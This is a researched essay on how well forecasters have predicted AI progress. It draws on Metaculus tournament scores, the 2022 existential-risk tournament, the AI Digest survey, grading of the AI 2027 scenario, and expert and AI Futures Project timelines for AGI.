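The average log score was 0.701, which Prieto described as narrowly beating chance. The logarithm is almost certainly base 2, as in his scoring of the Hypermind forecasts. He referred to base 2 in a comment on the study, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives base-2 formulas for the site's older scores. (The site's tournament leaderboards switched to natural logarithms in 2022, as Metaculus (2022) announced, so scores from different pages may not be comparable.) Since each point then means a doubling, the averages translate into these typical ratios:

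| Questions | Average log score | Probability on the truth, relative to a flat forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI tournament | 0.701 | 1.6 times |
| Earlier AI series | 1.766 | 3.4 times |
| All settled numerical questions on Metaculus | 2.17 | 4.5 times |

The tournament average depends heavily on a few questions. Half of the total score came from four benchmark questions on which the crowd concentrated its probability in a narrow range around the correct answer. The two questions on graphics cards lowered the average from 0.93 to 0.70. The median score was 0.868, which means the crowd gave the outcome 1.8 times the probability that a flat forecast would. The median is less sensitive to extreme scores than the average.

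About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat one. The share was lower for benchmarks (19 of 32) than for everything else (29 of 37). Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus and co-author of its reply to Grilo, warned that people might misread the 70%. In his example of the two dice, someone who knows the true odds beats a flat forecast only when the total is from 5 to 9, which happens two times in three. Even a perfect forecast can therefore beat a flat one less than 70% of the time, so the figure doesn't mean that the crowd failed on the other 30%.

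Mühlbacher also objected that comparing the tournament with the rest of Metaculus is unfair. Many of the tournament questions (32 of the 69, by Prieto's figures) closed more than a year before their answers were known, whereas forecasters on a typical Metaculus question can keep updating until much closer to that point. He suggested averaging scores over the whole time a question was open, though he expected the overall result to be similar. Prieto agreed that the early closing was an important caveat if other questions usually closed much less than a year early, which he hadn't checked.

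Prieto suggested that the scores may have been low because the AI questions were harder, or because they attracted less effort despite the prizes. Requiring people to answer every question in a round may also have contributed, since it gave them a reason to guess quickly on subjects they knew little about.

The forecasters in the earlier series, from late 2019 and early 2020, were a more select mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Their average score of 1.766 suggests that expertise might help a great deal, but it comes from only 11 settled numerical questions, which were different from those in the later series. On 23 yes/no questions the group averaged 0.246, equivalent to putting 59% on the right answer each time. Prieto found no sign of bias in their forecasts, and had too few questions to look at categories separately.

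### Horizon and crowd size

As with the grant predictions, Prieto found no relationship between accuracy and horizon. Here the organisers set the questions, so the forecasters' own choice of questions cannot explain the result. But the estimate is imprecise. His 95% interval for the effect of horizon runs from −0.002 to 0.002 points per day. Over a year, 0.002 points a day adds up to 0.73, which is more than the crowd's average advantage over a flat forecast. The data are therefore compatible with no decline in accuracy, but also with the crowd losing its whole advantage when it forecasts a year further ahead.

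The shortest horizon was also about four months. Mühlbacher's objection is about how much better forecasters do in the last few weeks, which a flat trend between four months and two years would not show.

Questions with more forecasters didn't have better scores either. An earlier analysis of a larger set of Metaculus questions had found that they did, but Prieto thought time might explain that result, because questions gain both forecasters and information as they get older. He also suspected that adding forecasters beyond the first few dozen makes little difference, and the tournament questions each had between 25 and 100.

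### Does the pattern say anything about AI?

Prieto had several doubts about reading the results as a sign that AI improves surprisingly quickly on well-defined tests while the attention it gets and its effects on the world lag behind. Most of the top 500 supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors, so their growth is a poor measure of the computing power available for AI. The number of preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Forecasts that overestimated either are therefore weak evidence that people overestimate AI's wider effects.

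Most of the questions came due before OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards, and Prieto wrote that the time before those releases already felt "qualitatively different". The latest questions in his data were about February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out. His study therefore covers a period when a new record on an image benchmark was a typical sign of progress, and it doesn't measure how well the same crowd would have forecast later progress.

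Mühlbacher asked how likely it was that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmark progress and would do so again on a similar number of new questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that it had done so up to then, but gave no probability that it would continue. He said the bias could disappear if AI progress slowed, which he wouldn't bet on, or if forecasters learned from their mistakes. He expected they already had to some extent, and said he had become more bullish himself. He thought the evidence of bias in the other categories was much weaker, because they had fewer questions and the price spikes behind the worst computing forecasts were temporary. The exchange prompted Metaculus to open a question on whether its forecasters would keep underestimating benchmark progress.

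## Later scored forecasts and what they imply for AI timelines

Metaculus's follow-up question asked for the average outcome percentile on later benchmark questions. An answer above 0.5 meant expecting forecasters to keep underestimating outcomes, while one below 0.5 meant expecting them to overestimate, for example because they had overreacted to Prieto's post. Metaculus also reminded people to revise their benchmark forecasts if the crowd's answer was far from 0.5. This was sensible advice, but following it would help remove the bias people were predicting.

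Metaculus's forecasts may already have improved by then. In July 2022, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach by the end of June 2023 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. As he reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Metaculus's forecasts from the same day were similar and did slightly better. But two benchmarks are too few to show that the bias had gone, and forecasters in a larger tournament in 2022 did much worse.

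### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

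By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) concluded that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had put on what AI achieved in four tests:

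| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These seem to be the chances they gave to a result at least that good. If so, the three benchmark rows give average outcome percentiles of about 0.88 for superforecasters and 0.70 for domain experts. Prieto's figure for Metaculus was 0.63, so the superforecasters had a much larger bias in the same direction. But all four results came from rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be.

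The participants greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. For 2024, the median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' greater optimism made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate, which fits the institute's finding that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

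### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040.

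| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
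| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The later levels date from after OpenAI announced its o3 model.)

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly right, with Cybench the one clear miss. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but the forecast was almost 13 points below the corrected score. After that correction, two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, a much weaker bias than in the 2022 tournament.

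Epoch AI found it most striking how far the respondents underestimated revenue. They did so partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

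This is the opposite of the pattern in Prieto's economic category, but his questions were about things like stock-market values, which depend on much more than AI. His account of public attention lagging behind AI's abilities held up better, since the respondents expected three times as much public concern as there was.

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people without expert training.

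In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then improves itself to superhuman levels during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added in July raised this to about 75%. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than they had predicted, growth in computing power was mostly on pace, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead.

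Lifland and Kokotajlo use the pace to shift the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* puts the start of the rapid self-improvement 21 months after its publication and the end 33 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the range is roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. This calculation assumes that the later stages will slip by the same proportion as the early ones, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. When they allowed for that in February, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

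A scenario contains no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also points out that *AI 2027* described the path its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario's therefore shouldn't have surprised them.

### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

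Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025. He was more bullish than most of its members, yet he forecast a top FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026. The top score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

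The errors in mathematics were even larger. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

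Many of his examples are forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had already passed by October. This biases the comparison toward forecasts that were too low, because one that is too high can't fail until the final date. Todd forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, and nobody can count that as a miss before January. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) had a similar problem. Only seven of 41 questions about when something would happen had answers, and six of those events had come early. Events running late couldn't be in the data yet. Still, the gap between 32% and 94% on FrontierMath is far too large to explain this way.

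### Why the groups differed

FrontierMath also allows an unusually direct comparison of forecasters. AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were right. More than half a year later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and he was at the bullish end of his panel. AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so its respondents already followed AI closely and expected a lot from it. Those high expectations helped them in a year of rapid progress but might have led them to do badly in a slow one.

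Timing also matters when comparing these forecasts, because the 2022 participants were forecasting up to almost three years ahead and had never seen ChatGPT, while the AI Digest survey covered a single year and gave respondents recent scores to start from.

The choice of benchmark can even determine whether forecasters guess too high or too low. A model that already scores 72% on SWE-bench Verified has at most 28 points left to gain, so a forecaster who expects rapid progress can easily guess too high. A model that scores 2% on a new test can improve far more than forecasters expect. Todd says he had overlooked the shape of the curve at low scores, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so progress can look negligible for a while and then seem sudden.

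### From short-range scores to long-range dates

The AI forecasts scored above were made at most about three years ahead, while a median date of 2050 for general AI is 24 years away. Prieto's finding that longer horizons didn't reduce accuracy also covers only a few years.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study of them. He learned little, because few of the forecasts came with probabilities, there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with, and often nobody had planned to check them. Many were also too vague to score. For example, Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that passes IQ tests but can do nothing else would fulfill a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

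Muehlhauser considered the political scientist Philip Tetlock's work the closest to what he needed. Tetlock had asked experts for political and economic forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but his 2005 book could report results mainly for one to two years and three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over the longer period, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected.

Without long-range scores, one option is to trust the long-range views of people who forecast well in the short range. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried. Those estimates were of catastrophe, not arrival dates, and 38 questions on mixed subjects are a noisy measure of anyone's skill at forecasting AI. In the AI Digest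 survey, which is more directly relevant to timelines, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

Another option is to extend the trend instead of relying on forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Even the groups' median forecasts didn't beat the trend rule. The institute cautions that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. It can also be unclear which trend to extend. In early 2025, Todd didn't know whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and those forecasts turned out too slow.

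Predicting a date from a trend also requires knowing what value the trend must reach. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate falls below a set level. The AI Futures Project previously used this measure to predict when coding would be automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say this method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any length would be. Knowing exactly what METR will measure next year wouldn't settle either question.

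### Before 2028 or around 2050?

In spring 2026, the institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave new forecasts for the AI Futures Project. The two groups define their milestones differently:

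| | Expert panel | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AGI | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| Ability | Beats a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks | Beats top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Other conditions | On sale, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
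| Forecast | 80% likely before 2100; if so, median 2050 | 35–65% likely before 2028 |

The panel's 2050 is less simple than it looks. It applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and "arrives" means that more than half of the panelists agree it exists. The median expert put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065, again on that condition. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The date with even odds overall would then fall in the late 2050s. (This combines medians from separate answers, so it is only approximate.)

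Letting the panel vote avoids the vagueness of the 1964 forecast, but it means forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to an earlier question because even the slowest of that question's scenarios for the end of 2030 described AI at or close to AGI.

Differences in definition explain little of the gap. The AI Futures Project's definition requires more ability than the panel's, since it compares AI with top experts. Yet the project gives AI a higher chance of meeting that definition before 2028 than the panel gives AGI before 2039. The panel's other conditions could delay its date by some years, for instance if a company kept its best system for internal use, but hardly by decades.

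The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will reach the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It expects this will probably happen in 2027. The forecast changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had sped progress up 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

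If METR's estimate is right, their own model's three-month forecast was wrong, which makes its longer forecasts harder to trust. They changed their dates in response, having already changed them earlier that year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The new forecast can be tested soon, since 2027 ends in little more than a year.

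### Should underestimated benchmarks bring timelines forward?

The first argument for earlier dates is that the Metaculus crowd, the 2022 participants and the expert panel all underestimated AI on most tests. The panel also seems to assume a slowdown in its longer forecasts. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At this rate, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at just over three hours. Anyone who expects AGI in 2050 because of a similar slowdown should probably choose an earlier date.

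The counterargument is that many people who expect advanced AI to arrive late don't dispute the benchmark results. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that advanced AI is decades away, and Epoch AI points out that his disagreement with Lifland is largely about how much benchmarks reveal. RE-Bench, for example, uses tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel projects and millions of lines of code. Unexpectedly high scores can even support Erdil's view. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. If AI can go from 2% to 94% on FrontierMath without such an effect, high scores may be a weaker sign of general ability than many people had assumed.

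Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. The panel already became more bullish between summer 2025 and spring 2026, when superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. Someone who has already adjusted her timeline for the surprises of 2025 shouldn't adjust it again each time she reads about them.

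How far a forecaster should move her date therefore depends on how she got it. If she extended a benchmark trend that has since sped up, the same method now gives an earlier date. If she already expected high scores and thinks messy, long-running work will cause the delay, the scores give her little reason to change it. The revenue figures are stronger evidence against her view, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them, and even AI Digest's enthusiasts expected only about half the actual revenue. But revenue can grow fivefold from a small base long before AI can do every office job, so the figures don't justify moving her date from 2050 to 2027.
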